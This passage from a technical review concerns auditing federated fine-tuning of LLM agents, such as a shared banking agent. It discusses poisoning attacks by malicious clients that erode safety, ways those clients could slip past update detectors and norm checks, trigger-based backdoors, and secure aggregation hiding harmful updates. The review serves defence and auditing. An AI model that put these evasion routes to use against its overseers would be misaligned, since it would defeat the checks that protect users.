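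The same repair also raised the score of a federation that had not been attacked, from 43.27 to 74.62, so it is better understood as extra safety training than as the removal of particular updates. A federation might prefer one repair to repeated audits, but the repair does not protect people who use earlier versions. Ye and colleagues measured its effect on safety only in written replies to harmful requests. These gains may not carry over to agentic tasks, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found with chat-based safety training.

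### Detectors trained on known attacks

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) first repeated the attack on newer models. With Llama-3.1-8B and plain averaging, two malicious clients out of ten lowered the Rule score from 90.77 to 60.77 and the MD-Judge score from 75.77 to 20.77. The server again drew three clients per round, so nearly half of the rounds included no malicious client.

They then found that harmful updates could be told apart after all. Ye and colleagues had compared clients' updates with one another, without using examples of known attacks. Tao and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on updates already labelled harmless or malicious. It looks only at changes to the adapter in the model's first layer and calculates

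risk score = σ(a·x + c)

Here x describes the direction of the change, a and c are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 or more counts as suspicious. A classifier can detect a small but consistent difference that would disappear in a comparison of whole updates, which probably explains why the two studies disagree.

Tao and colleagues built three detectors around this classifier. Each gives client i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1.

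The step-level detector checks the update after each of a client's ten local training steps and keeps running totals of harmless and suspicious steps. Old totals shrink by 5% each time:

H ← 0.95H + harmless steps

S ← 0.95S + suspicious steps

wᵢ = H / (H + S)

If both totals start at zero and a client has eight harmless steps and two suspicious ones, its weight is 0.80. If nine of its next ten steps are suspicious, the harmless total H becomes 8.6 and the suspicious total S becomes 10.9. The weight falls only to 0.44, so a client with a good record keeps some influence after a bad round.

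The client-level detector scores only the final update from each round. It converts the score into a weight, penalizing scores above 0.8 much more heavily, and averages the weights from all rounds the client took part in.

The shadow-level detector requires each client to train a second adapter, which the server uses for detection but never adds to the shared model. If a share ρ of its steps looks suspicious, the client's weight is (1 − ρ)⁷. One suspicious step in ten cuts the weight to 0.48, and five in ten cut it to less than 0.01.

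The server multiplies each client's weight by the amount of data it holds and divides by the total:

share of client i = nᵢwᵢ / (n₁w₁ + … + nₖwₖ)

Suppose three clients hold equal amounts of data and have weights of 1, 0.01 and 0.01. The first client gets 98% of the influence, even though the other two outnumber it. But if all three have weights of 0.01, dividing by the total weight gives each of them a third, just as it would if all three had weights of 1. The server therefore skips the round and keeps the old model whenever the average weight is below 0.2.

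The next table gives Rule scores with three malicious clients in ten, apart from the first row.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 90.77 | 97.69 |
| Plain averaging | 51.73 | 60.77 |
| DnC | 60.00 | 80.58 |
| Step-level detector | 88.85 | 70.38 |
| Client-level detector | 84.42 | 69.04 |
| Shadow-level detector | 91.92 | 97.88 |

The shadow-level detector restored the original level of safety in both models. The other two detectors worked well for Llama, but for Qwen they did worse than DnC, an older method that needs no labelled examples. A detector that works for one model may therefore not work for another, and Tao and colleagues say that a new base model may need a newly trained classifier.

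The step-level and client-level detectors also become less precise during training, because clients' updates look less like the examples the classifier learned from as the shared model changes and the learning rate falls. Tao and colleagues therefore fix the weights from these two detectors after round 20. If a bank's logs deteriorated in round 50, the bank would keep the good weight it had earned earlier. The shadow adapter largely avoids the decline in precision because it starts from the same point and uses the same learning rate each time, but it doubled the memory needed for training in their tests.

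False alarms also matter because they exclude clients with useful data. In one test with two malicious clients out of ten, about a third of the training steps that the step-level detector flagged came from harmless clients. The shadow-level detector raised no false alarms in that test. Still, a bank that handles unusual business, such as fraud investigations, might have good reasons for sending updates unlike those of other clients.

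All three detectors learned from labels that recorded whether an update came from a malicious dataset, rather than whether it caused harm. The test attacks used the same kinds of malicious data as the training examples. This training would not teach a detector to flag updates from the programming examples that lowered safety in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. For the same reason, a detector might pass an update from a careless bank whose logs look ordinary. The detectors also rely on clients to produce the updates they inspect, so a client could evade them by cheating at this step.

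### A defence for changing tasks

Banks would probably train their agent on new kinds of work over time, and attacks might change as well. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FCL*, designed a defence for federations that learn one task after another. It has two parts, a detector that learns new attacks without forgetting old ones and a method that gives different parts of the same update different weights. It works as follows:

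1. Before each new task, Ma and colleagues train the detector on labelled updates for that task. They remove from each adjustment the part that would alter features important for recognising earlier attacks.
2. During a round, the detector gives each local training step a risk score between 0 and 1. These steps come from a separate training run, as in the shadow-level method.
3. The client's safety score is s = (1 − ρ)^η, where ρ is the share of suspicious steps and η controls how strict the penalty is.
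4. If the average safety score of the clients in that round is too low, the server skips the aggregation.
5. Otherwise, it gives each client a base weight in proportion to its data multiplied by its safety score.
6. For each module, meaning each part of the model with its own adapter matrices, the server measures how far the client's update departs in size and direction from past updates. It calls this deviation D and keeps only a fraction g of the client's change to that module: g = exp(−λ(1 − s)D).
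7. The server adds the weighted changes to the old model. It then updates its record of normal behaviour using only clients with high safety scores and small deviations.

In step 6, λ controls how strict the module check is. If λ = 1 and D = 2, a client with a safety score of 0.5 keeps 37% of its change to that module. A client with a perfect score keeps all of its change, however unusual it is. This protects harmless clients that are learning something new, but the module check cannot stop an attacker whom the detector has missed completely.

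The module check made little difference to the average Rule score at the end of the four main tasks, which was 92.54 with the check and 92.78 without it. When Ma and colleagues continued training on a fifth topic without updating the detector, the score was 95.57 with the check and 88.58 without it. The check may therefore help mainly in situations for which the detector has no examples.

The defence needs labelled examples before every task, which is a practical obstacle. Ma and colleagues knew which clients were malicious because they had set up the attack. The banks would need examples of attacks on invoice processing before training an agent for that task, and they would have none for an attack nobody had thought of. The study also didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence or coordinate with one another.

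### How the verdict depends on the date

Ma and colleagues also measured safety after each of the four tasks, which covered requests about physical and public safety, privacy, property and deception, and digital security, in that order. Each task lasted 100 rounds and used Llama-3.1-8B. Three in ten clients were malicious, and each round drew three clients. The table shows the Rule score on the first topic as training moved on to the others.

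| Defence | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 46.62 | 46.85 | 36.60 | 43.12 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step-level | 84.38 | 92.07 | 47.55 | 92.54 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client-level | 62.47 | 61.54 | 41.96 | 68.76 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow-level | 53.38 | 89.98 | 79.72 | 92.77 |
| Safe-FCL | 90.44 | 94.41 | 85.55 | 93.71 |

If an auditor required a score of at least 80, the model with the step-level detector would pass after stages 1, 2 and 4 but fail badly after stage 3. An auditor who tested only the final version would record 92.54 and not know that an earlier version had failed on more than half of the same requests. An auditor who stopped after stage 2 would have approved the system and missed the failure at stage 3.

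Comparing only the final versions also makes the defences look more alike than they were. Across all topics learned so far, Safe-FCL beat the shadow-level detector by an average of 0.41 points after stage 4 but about 5 points after stage 3. After stage 1, Safe-FCL led by 37 points on the first topic, even though the shadow-level detector had performed best in the tests by Tao and colleagues.

Under every method, the model became less safe on the first topic during stage 3. The comparison includes no federation without malicious clients, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the attack and how much from the change of topic. A weaker detector may explain part of it, since the step-level detector's average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 81.28% in that stage. But a detector's accuracy is a poor substitute for testing the model, because the client-level detector's accuracy rose from 86.67%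 to 91.11% in the same stage while its model's score on the first topic dropped by about 20 points.

The collapse did not recur when Ma and colleagues changed the order of the topics. With digital security first and physical safety last, the step-level detector scored 85.08, 87.88, 92.77 and 88.11 on the first topic. The first topic differed between the two orders, but property and deception came third in both, so the scores on it can be compared directly. After stage 3, the detector scored 44.06 on that topic in the original order and 86.01 in the new one. The topic alone can't explain the collapse, which must also depend on earlier training or on chance, including which clients the server drew. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeated runs of each order.

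The four scores are also 100 rounds apart, so the model might have become unsafe early in stage 3 or just before its end, and it might have recovered within a few rounds of stage 4. A federation that released a new version every round could have sent its clients anywhere from one unsafe version to well over a hundred.

### Written answers and tool calls

The safety scores from Ye, Tao, Ma and their colleagues all come from written answers. A model that explained how to commit fraud would score badly, but none of these tests included a payment function to check whether the model would use it. In Fed-SE, Chen, Shi and colleagues used federated learning to train agents that take actions, but they measured only task success, not whether the agents took forbidden actions.

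The fall from 90.77 to 60.77 therefore can't be converted into a number of unauthorised payments. Gupta and colleagues found that refusals in chat poorly predict tool calls, so a harmful update could change an agent's answers more than its actions, or the reverse.

Harmful updates may also be harder to recognise when clients train on trajectories. A harmful answer differs in subject from a harmless one, but a trajectory in which an agent pays an invoice without checking the account may differ from a careful one by only one missing call, and both end with a paid invoice. If similar training produces similar updates, as Ye and colleagues argue, the server would have even less evidence for identifying harmful updates than in their experiments.

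## What an auditor can see when data stay private

An auditor of the three banks' shared agent might want to inspect the training data, the update each bank sends, the combined model, the version each bank runs after adapting it, and that version's trajectories. Federated learning keeps the data and the trajectories inside each bank. Many federations also hide the individual updates, because an update can reveal the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard model with separate weights for each word. The weights that change in one phone's update show which words its owner has typed.

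Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. Differential privacy adds noise to limit how much any one participant's data can affect the result. The table shows what the server, or an auditor working with it, can see.

| Evidence | Federated learning alone | Secure aggregation added | Differential privacy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
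| One bank's update | Visible | Hidden | Noisy if the bank adds noise before sending |
| Combined model | Visible | Visible | Visible, with noise in its weights |
| One bank's local version | The server can rebuild it from the update, but can't see later changes | Hidden | As without it, but the rebuilt copy is noisy if the update is |
| Local trajectories | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

### Secure aggregation

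In the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every weight. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so each masked value looks random. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and the banks' updates to one weight, converted to whole numbers, are 10, 20 and 50:

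| Bank | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | +700, +150 | 860 |
| Second | 20 | −700, +420 | 740 |
| Third | 50 | −150, −420 | 480 |

The values sent add up to 2,080, which wraps around to 80, the true total. The server can't distinguish updates of 10, 20 and 50 from updates of 26, 27 and 27. For a weighted average, each bank multiplies its update by its number of examples, then masks the result.

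If a bank loses its connection midway, its masks no longer cancel. The banks therefore hold shares of one another's secrets, and enough of them together can reconstruct a missing bank's masks. A dishonest server could pretend that a bank had dropped out in order to obtain its masks. To prevent that, each bank adds a second mask, and the others help remove either its paired masks or its second mask, but never both.

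The protocol gives little protection in a very small group. Two banks that work together can subtract their own updates from the total and obtain the third bank's update exactly. Kale describes a similar attack in which a coordinator fills a round with clients it controls, except for one real target. His draft therefore requires a minimum number of participants per round, set at 25 in its example configuration.

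### Differential privacy

A sum can also reveal something about the data behind it, as can the finished model. Differential privacy limits this with a guarantee about the whole training procedure M:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The inequality must hold for every set S of possible results and for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one privacy unit, such as a record, a customer or a bank. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Kale requires deployments to state the unit, because protecting single records may do little to protect a customer who has thousands of them.

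To achieve this guarantee, each client first shrinks its update if the update's length exceeds a limit C. Random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C is then added, and who adds it depends on the type of differential privacy. Under local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update, which requires the least trust but can make the model less useful. Under central differential privacy, a trusted component adds the noise after aggregation. Under distributed differential privacy, each client adds a small share of the required noise, usually alongside secure aggregation.

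The privacy guarantee weakens with each round. Kale gives an example with 250 organisations, of which 25 take part in each of 100 rounds, and δ = 0.000001. With σ at 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0, ε is about 7.5, 4.4 and 2.9 respectively. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 2.9 means that a result can be up to 18 times as likely with an organisation's data as without them. At 7.5 the factor is about 1,800. The three banks all train in every round, so with σ at 2.0 their ε would exceed 35 after 100 rounds, which is no practical protection for a bank as a whole.

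*DisAgg* (2026) claims that combining secure aggregation with distributed differential privacy provably prevents anyone from reconstructing individual users' data. Kale is more cautious and notes that, at usable settings, noise has protected deep models less well than shallow ones. His caution seems right because the guarantee's strength depends on ε.

### Why private updates defeat the detectors

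The detectors in Safe-FedLLM and Safe-FCL, like the newer method *FedLNS* (2026), score each client separately, so they need the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. Sending only the shadow adapter openly would not solve this problem, because each bank trains that adapter on its private data too.

*BaFFLe* (2020) had already pointed out that when updates are hidden, nobody can hold a client accountable for what it contributed. Kale concludes that no single mechanism can fully satisfy both goals and requires each federation to record its choice. A federation can hide the updates and test only the result, let a trusted party inspect the updates, or use techniques that allow limited checks without revealing them.

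### Tests that remain possible

An auditor can always test the combined model, whatever measures protect the updates. If its unsafe-action rate rises from 1% to 4% after a round, the auditor knows that the new version is worse but not which bank's update caused the increase. The test may also miss a problem that appears only with one bank's customers, or only after that bank adapts the model.

The banks can look for such problems themselves. In BaFFLe, clients test the combined model on their own data and vote to accept or reject it, which works with secure aggregation because nobody needs to see an individual update. But a client can lie about its results. If three banks measure unsafe-action rates of 2%, 3% and 12%, and the third reports 0%, the average falls from 5.7% to 1.7%. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019) addresses false scores in a scheme for classifiers that collects yes-or-no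 reports and uses majority voting, so a client gains nothing by exaggerating. However, if the banks vote honestly on whether the rate is within a 5% limit, they will accept the model by two to one, and the third bank will receive a model that is dangerous for its customers. Giving every bank a veto would protect the third bank, but would let a malicious bank block every release. Scores can also leak information, and Kale advises against publishing per-round results if someone could compare them to learn about a small group.

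Trusted hardware makes it harder to file false reports. It runs a program in a protected part of a processor and signs a statement of what ran. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), an auditor and a model provider load the model, test code and test data into such hardware, then publish the signed results in a public registry. The prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama-3.1. With this method, the auditor could keep the test scenarios secret from the banks, and each bank could keep its local version secret from the auditor. But everyone has to trust the hardware, and the signature doesn't show whether the test was a good one. For an agent, the test would also have to include the prompts, memory and tools that the bank actually uses. If a bank supplied trajectories instead of running the agent in the hardware, it could leave out the bad ones before loading them.

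A cryptographic proof can show that an update has a certain property without revealing the update. Kale suggests proving that the update's length is within the limit C, but leaves open whether existing methods can handle updates with millions of values. More seriously, a short update can still be harmful, and a bank that sent the same small harmful change every round would pass the check every time.

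*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two other ways to keep some ability to find malicious clients. FedGT tests clients in groups instead of one at a time, but three banks are too few to form groups that hide much. PEAR measures the similarity of encrypted updates, which may not help against unsafe training data, since Ye and colleagues compared updates and found that the harmful ones did not stand out.

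### Silent failures and alignment erosion

Limited visibility could also hide a decline that nobody intended. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, describe six kinds:

- Amplified bias is a wider gap in performance between demographic groups than before training.
- Confidence miscalibration means that the model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy.
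- Fairness collapse is a growing difference in how well the model serves different clients.
- Adaptation misalignment occurs when a round of narrow local training damages general abilities or safety.
- Out-of-domain degradation means that a model specialised for one client does badly on other clients' data.
- Alignment erosion is a gradual loss of safety, persona or factual reliability, even when task accuracy stays high.

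To define alignment erosion, Oh and Bui use a score S(F, c) between 0 and 1 for how well model F complies with constraint c. F_pre is the original model, F_k is client k's version after local training, and F_agg(T) is the combined model after T rounds. Erosion begins with a loss at a client:

S(F_k, c) < S(F_pre, c)

The next round starts from the average of these slightly worse adapters, so small losses can accumulate until

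S(F_agg(T), c) ≪ S(F_pre, c)

If compliance starts at 0.98 and falls by 0.002 per round, it reaches 0.78 after 100 rounds. In a test with 500 scenarios, that is one fewer compliant scenario per round, too small a change to notice by comparing consecutive versions.

The formula shows only that losses can accumulate. Later rounds might reverse them, or the decline might level off. Oh and Bui argue that safety declines gradually in federations, but they ran no training experiments to measure this. The evidence they cite for safety loss includes a finding from centralised training that ten examples can compromise a model's safety.

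Their claim that the decline would stay hidden is stronger for local versions than for the combined model. The server can't compute S(F_k, c) for a bank without access to that bank's version or its outputs. But secure aggregation still lets the server test the combined model after every round, so it could see that model's score fall from 0.98 to 0.78. Ma and colleagues found sharp changes of this kind in written answers when they tested stage by stage, though some of their clients were attackers.

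Oh and Bui also compared twelve benchmarks, six for federated learning and six for centralised training. They rated whether each benchmark measures each failure directly, partly or not at all. They judged that four of the centralised benchmarks (DecodingTrust, JailbreakBench, TrustLLM and HarmBench) measure alignment erosion directly. Among the federated benchmarks, they judged that only FedLLM-Bench measures it, and only partly. They conclude that federated benchmarks mostly measure system performance, while centralised ones measure behaviour but need access to the model.

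This comparison is based on Oh and Bui's reading of what the benchmarks cover, and they acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement. The top ratings for alignment erosion are generous, because a benchmark such as HarmBench measures safety at one moment, so an auditor would have to repeat it across model versions to detect erosion. The need for access is also less of an obstacle than they suggest if the auditor has the combined model. None of the twelve benchmarks was designed to test harmful tool calls, so the comparison leaves out the harms that matter most to the banks.

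### A safety guard trained across organisations

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning*, used federated learning to train FGLGuard, a guard for multi-agent systems. FGLGuard is a small network that reads the agents' recent messages and which agents can write to which. It gives each agent a risk score, and an agent's final score is the highest of its own score and the scores of the agents that write to it. If the final score is too high, the guard lets the agent rewrite its output once, then blocks it if the new version still fails.

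Each operator labels its own records with a judge model and trains the guard on them. It keeps the records but sends the server its trained weights and the amount of data used. At the end, it also sends a risk score and a safe-or-unsafe label for each validation episode, so the server can set a common threshold. The server can calculate from these labels what share of an operator's validation episodes the judge considered unsafe. In the published procedure, each operator also sends its weights separately, without the masking of secure aggregation, so "privacy-preserving" here means the records stay local.

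Yu and colleagues simulated four operators. The table gives the probability that a guard scores a random unsafe episode above a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator alone | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
| An earlier guard, trained on pooled records | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 |
| FGLGuard, federated | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 |

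Working together clearly helped, but the table does not show that federated training beats pooling, because the earlier guard had a somewhat different design. In a separate test on the same mixture of four datasets, federated and pooled training scored within 0.03 of each other on every dataset. The operators in the main test were also unrealistically alike, because Yu and colleagues split one collection of episodes among them at random. When the researchers split Agent-SafetyBench so unevenly that half the operators had no unsafe episodes, the federated guard scored only 0.578, compared with about 0.7 for pooled training.

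The best evidence about actions comes from AgentDojo, where software checks whether an attacker's hidden instructions achieved their goal. FGLGuard reduced successful attacks from 40.1% to 23.0%, and the agents completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 57.5% without it. On Agent-SafetyBench, the deployed guard checked only final answers, because checking tool calls as well reduced completed tasks from 72.5% to 66.4% and barely improved safety. The safety score there counts an episode as safe if the guard blocks the final answer, even if the agent has already done something unsafe, such as making a forbidden payment.

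The labels are uncertain too. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to relabel samples of 100 Agent-SafetyBench episodes and compared its verdicts with the original judge's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38 to 0.43. Yet for FGLGuard, both judges gave the same overall safety rates, 62% without rewriting and 66% with it, so two judges can agree on a system's overall rate while disagreeing about many individual episodes. If each bank used a different judge, a difference in their reported rates might come from the judges rather than the agents.

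### Records an auditor could request

An auditor who can't see the updates can still ask for reliable records of each round. Kale's Internet-Draft describes what those records might contain. It is an individual proposal, not an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, and the July 2026 version expires in January 2027.

Kale's audit log covers the training configuration, the state of each round, participants' actions, cumulative privacy loss and decisions to release a version. It should not contain raw data or readable updates. Each release record should name the model version, the rounds that produced it and the person or body that approved it, and should include a summary of its evaluation. Auditors should be able to see these records, subject to access rules.

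Secure aggregation does not prove that the server added up the updates correctly or released the resulting model. Kale therefore describes optional signed records that commit the server to a list of participants, a total and a model version. An auditor could use these records to check that the model under test is the one the round produced.

The draft says much less about harmful actions. It recommends testing released models for memorised data and sensitive outputs, and evaluating them to guard against malicious updates, but sets no test scenarios or limit on the unsafe-action rate. In its example configuration, the server deletes combined updates after 30 days but keeps audit logs for 365. Suppose the banks used those settings and discovered an unauthorised payment after two months. The auditor could find out which rounds produced the agent, but could examine the combined updates from those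 rounds only if the banks had kept the model versions from before and after each round.

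## How to test successive versions of a system

An auditor who can run the combined model after every round can audit its successive versions as follows:

1. Before the first round, write down the criteria, the highest acceptable unsafe-action rate and what will happen if a version exceeds it.
2. Choose a reference version, normally the last one that passed a full audit, and test it on many more scenarios than later versions will get.
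3. Prepare scenarios with simulated accounts, mail and payments, so that the agent can attempt a forbidden transfer without moving money.
4. Run a small test after every round and a full audit at set points or after a large change.
5. Have the same judge label every trajectory.
6. Compare the results with those of the reference version and the previous version.
7. Decide whether to continue, investigate, pause training or return to an earlier version.
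8. Record the exact versions and settings.

### Criteria, reference version and scenarios

If the audit criteria change along with the system, nobody can tell which change produced a better result. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents repeatedly audited the prompts of a working multi-agent system and stopped when the ninth pass found no faults. The audit protocol had changed in response to earlier faults, so the clean result is hard to interpret. The study recommends a fixed protocol and two clean passes in a row before stopping.

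In the training process that Zhang and colleagues describe, each accepted version becomes a reference for later comparisons. This helps a developer see whether the latest change improved the system, but it can hide alignment erosion. Suppose the banks accept any version whose unsafe-action rate is within 1 point of the last accepted one. Ten successive rises of 0.9 points would all pass, leaving the rate 9 points higher. The auditor should therefore also keep one fixed reference and replace it only after a full audit.

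*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language model systems safely, recommends testing each update on two sets of scenarios. One is a regression set that stays the same, and the other is a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. It also proposes a simple measure of how much behaviour has changed between versions t and t + 1:

D = P(outcome under version t ≠ outcome under version t + 1)

Suppose that on 400 fixed scenarios, 12 safe outcomes become unsafe and 4 unsafe outcomes become safe. The unsafe-action rate rises by 2 percentage points (8/400), while D, the share of scenarios whose outcome changed, is 4% (16/400). The auditor should read those 16 pairs of trajectories first. D depends on how finely the auditor defines outcomes. If the only categories were "paid" and "declined", D would not count a payment that now goes to a different account.

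*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests building the regression set from core workflows and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents changes, or after a major update to the documents. For the banks, a merged tool description, a new member bank or any new combination of agent versions in a team should also trigger a full audit.

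A full audit can include what a small test leaves out, such as attacks spread over several turns and long runs without a restart. With 400 scenarios in each round's test and 4,000 in each of ten full audits, 100 rounds take 80,000 runs.

### What one round's test can detect

The following numbers are illustrative. The reference version has an unsafe-action rate of 2%, each round raises the true rate by 0.3 points, and the auditor runs 400 scenarios per round for 100 rounds. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

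√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.02 × 0.98/400) ≈ 0.7 points

One round's rise of 0.3 points is less than half of that. Comparing two rounds is harder still because both results vary, which gives their difference a standard error of about 1 point. A conventional test at the 5% level would flag a rise in about 9% of the early rounds, compared with 5% if nothing were changing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a single round's rise, the auditor would need about 29,000 scenarios for each version.

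Comparing each version with the fixed reference works better because the rises add up. But the auditor now makes 100 comparisons, and each one can raise a false alarm. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The comparisons share a reference, so they are not fully independent, but the chance of at least one false alarm still grows with the number of tests. A simple correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 100 tests, the rate is 0.05% per test, and a rise has to exceed 3.29 standard errors instead of 1.64 to count as significant.

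In round 16 the true rate is 6.8%, 4.8 points above the reference. The standard error of the difference is 1.44 points, so the difference is 3.33 standard errors. The auditor can therefore expect an alarm near round 16, although chance could bring it several rounds earlier or later. By then the agent attempts forbidden actions more than three times as often as the reference version did.

A version that takes no unsafe actions in testing may also have a true unsafe rate above zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no unsafe action in 300 scenarios would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A result of 0 in 300 is therefore consistent with a rate of about 1% at the 95% confidence level. Latif and colleagues report their unsafe rates with Wilson intervals, which remain usable for rates near zero. For 8 unsafe scenarios in 400, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 3.9%.

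### Evidence that builds up over rounds

Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of tests requires knowing that number in advance, and it ignores evidence from earlier rounds. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that don't require the number of tests in advance. Statisticians have warned since the 1940s that anyone who keeps collecting data until a result looks significant will eventually get one. Anytime-valid methods keep their error guarantee however often the auditor checks the data and whenever the auditor stops.

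Ramdas and colleagues explain these methods as betting. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets, before each result, against the hypothesis that the unsafe-action rate is still at most 2%. The odds are such that the auditor can't expect to gain if the hypothesis is true. After each bet, the auditor stakes everything again, so the gains and losses multiply. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole series:

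P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the hypothesis is true

With α = 0.05, the auditor raises an alarm when the money reaches 20.

For the banks, a suitable bet might be that the rate has risen to 5%. Each unsafe scenario multiplies the money by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and each safe one by 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.969. If the true rate is 2%, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair.

This bet has a weakness if the agent stays safe for a long time. An average round at 2% multiplies the money by about 0.008, so after many safe rounds a later decline would have to win back an enormous loss. The cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced, solves this by never carrying forward less than one unit. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

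evidence after round n = factor for round n × max(evidence after round n − 1, 1)

The average run length, which is the average time to an alarm when nothing has changed, measures how often false alarms occur. An alarm threshold of 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. With a threshold of 2,000, the auditor would wait at least 2,000 rounds on average for a false alarm.

The chance of a false alarm within 100 rounds is at most 5%. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new bet in every round and watching the most successful one, and by Ville's inequality, each of the 100 bets has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of ever reaching 2,000.

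The table shows what happens in the example if every round gives exactly its expected result.

| Round | Unsafe-action rate | Factor for the round | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 3.8% | 7.1 | 16 |
| 7 | 4.1% | 22 | 360 |
| 8 | 4.4% | 69 | 25,000 |

The evidence passes 2,000 in round 8, half as many rounds as the corrected comparison needed. Most of this gain comes from treating the 2% reference rate as known exactly. With the rate known, even a separate test of each round would raise an alarm at 20 unsafe scenarios in 400 (5%), a level the true rate reaches in round 10. This is the reason to test the reference version on many more scenarios than later versions.

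*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work in statistics, describes his 1971 proof that when false alarms must be very rare, CUSUM's worst-case delay in detecting a change is close to the shortest possible. Shin and colleagues add that the classical results assume known rates before and after the change, and an auditor rarely knows the rate after it. In the example, the evidence would usually shrink if the rate settled at 3%, because the bet on 5% gains only when more than about 3.3% of scenarios are unsafe. Shin and colleagues therefore average several detectors, each using a bet on a different change.

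The calculation also treats each round's results as new evidence, so the auditor should draw new scenarios from the same large pool each time. If the auditor reused a set of 400 scenarios that happened to be harder than the pool as a whole, the same sampling error would be counted again in every round.

### Sequential tests on language models

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to compare a changed model with a fixed baseline. Both models answer the same prompts, and a scoring program grades each answer from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, sets the bet on the next batch. The auditor needs to query both models but doesn't need their weights.

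Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Mistral to remove their safety training, producing ten altered checkpoints of each, and measured the toxicity of the models' text. For the Llama checkpoints most similar to the original, their test detected the change in almost 80% of attempts, using up to 2,000 samples per attempt. Larger changes took fewer samples to detect. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

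The test includes a tolerance ε because an auditor may not want an alarm for every small change. Dividing the factor for each prompt by e^ε means that only a difference larger than ε tends to increase the money. In one experiment, Llama became more toxic after training on unrelated tasks. One of the resulting models was even more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

The test works only if the prompts bring out the changed behaviour. Richter and colleagues warn that it was not designed for backdoors, behaviours that appear only with a particular trigger. If a bank's agent misbehaved only when an invoice contained a certain phrase, testing it on thousands of invoices without that phrase would not reveal the misbehaviour.

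In a full audit, people often choose scenarios as they go. If the agent mishandles one closed account, they may try ten more. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a search can support rigorous conclusions, sometimes after only 20 observations. The auditor tests whether the system falls below a set standard on some reasonably common type of case. Because the auditor looked for difficult cases, the results can't be used to estimate an average rate, and the banks should keep them separate from the unsafe-action rate.

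Zhou and colleagues also show why an audit that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. The result shows only that the auditor's strategy did not find any. It supports a general claim of safety only if that strategy would eventually find any failure of the relevant kind.

### Errors by the judge

So far the calculations have assumed that the judge is always right. If a judge recognises a share s of unsafe trajectories and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then

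measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

With s = 80% and f = 1%, a true rate of 2% is measured as about 2.6% and a true rate of 5% as about 4.95%, so a true rise of 3 points is measured as about 2.4. If an update to the judge raised f from 1% to 1.5%, the measured rate would rise by about 0.5 points even if the agent stayed the same, which is more than the real drift in one round of the example.

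The auditor should keep the judge and its instructions fixed. If the judge has to change, the new judge should also relabel the reference version's trajectories. Latif and colleagues, who supplemented their main judge with two others, warn that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable.

In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) give an example of the errors to expect. They fine-tuned models to recognise when differences between demographic groups matter, then looked for explanations that had become more harmful. A classifier first compared the old and new explanations for each prompt and flagged any increase in toxicity above a low threshold. A language model then reviewed the flagged pairs. In their validation, 72% of the cases this process reported were real, and it found 81% of all real cases.

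Suppose 25 of the scenarios in a bank had become worse. An audit with these error rates would report about 28 cases, of which 20 were real, and would miss 5. A smaller proportion of the reports would be correct if real changes were rarer.

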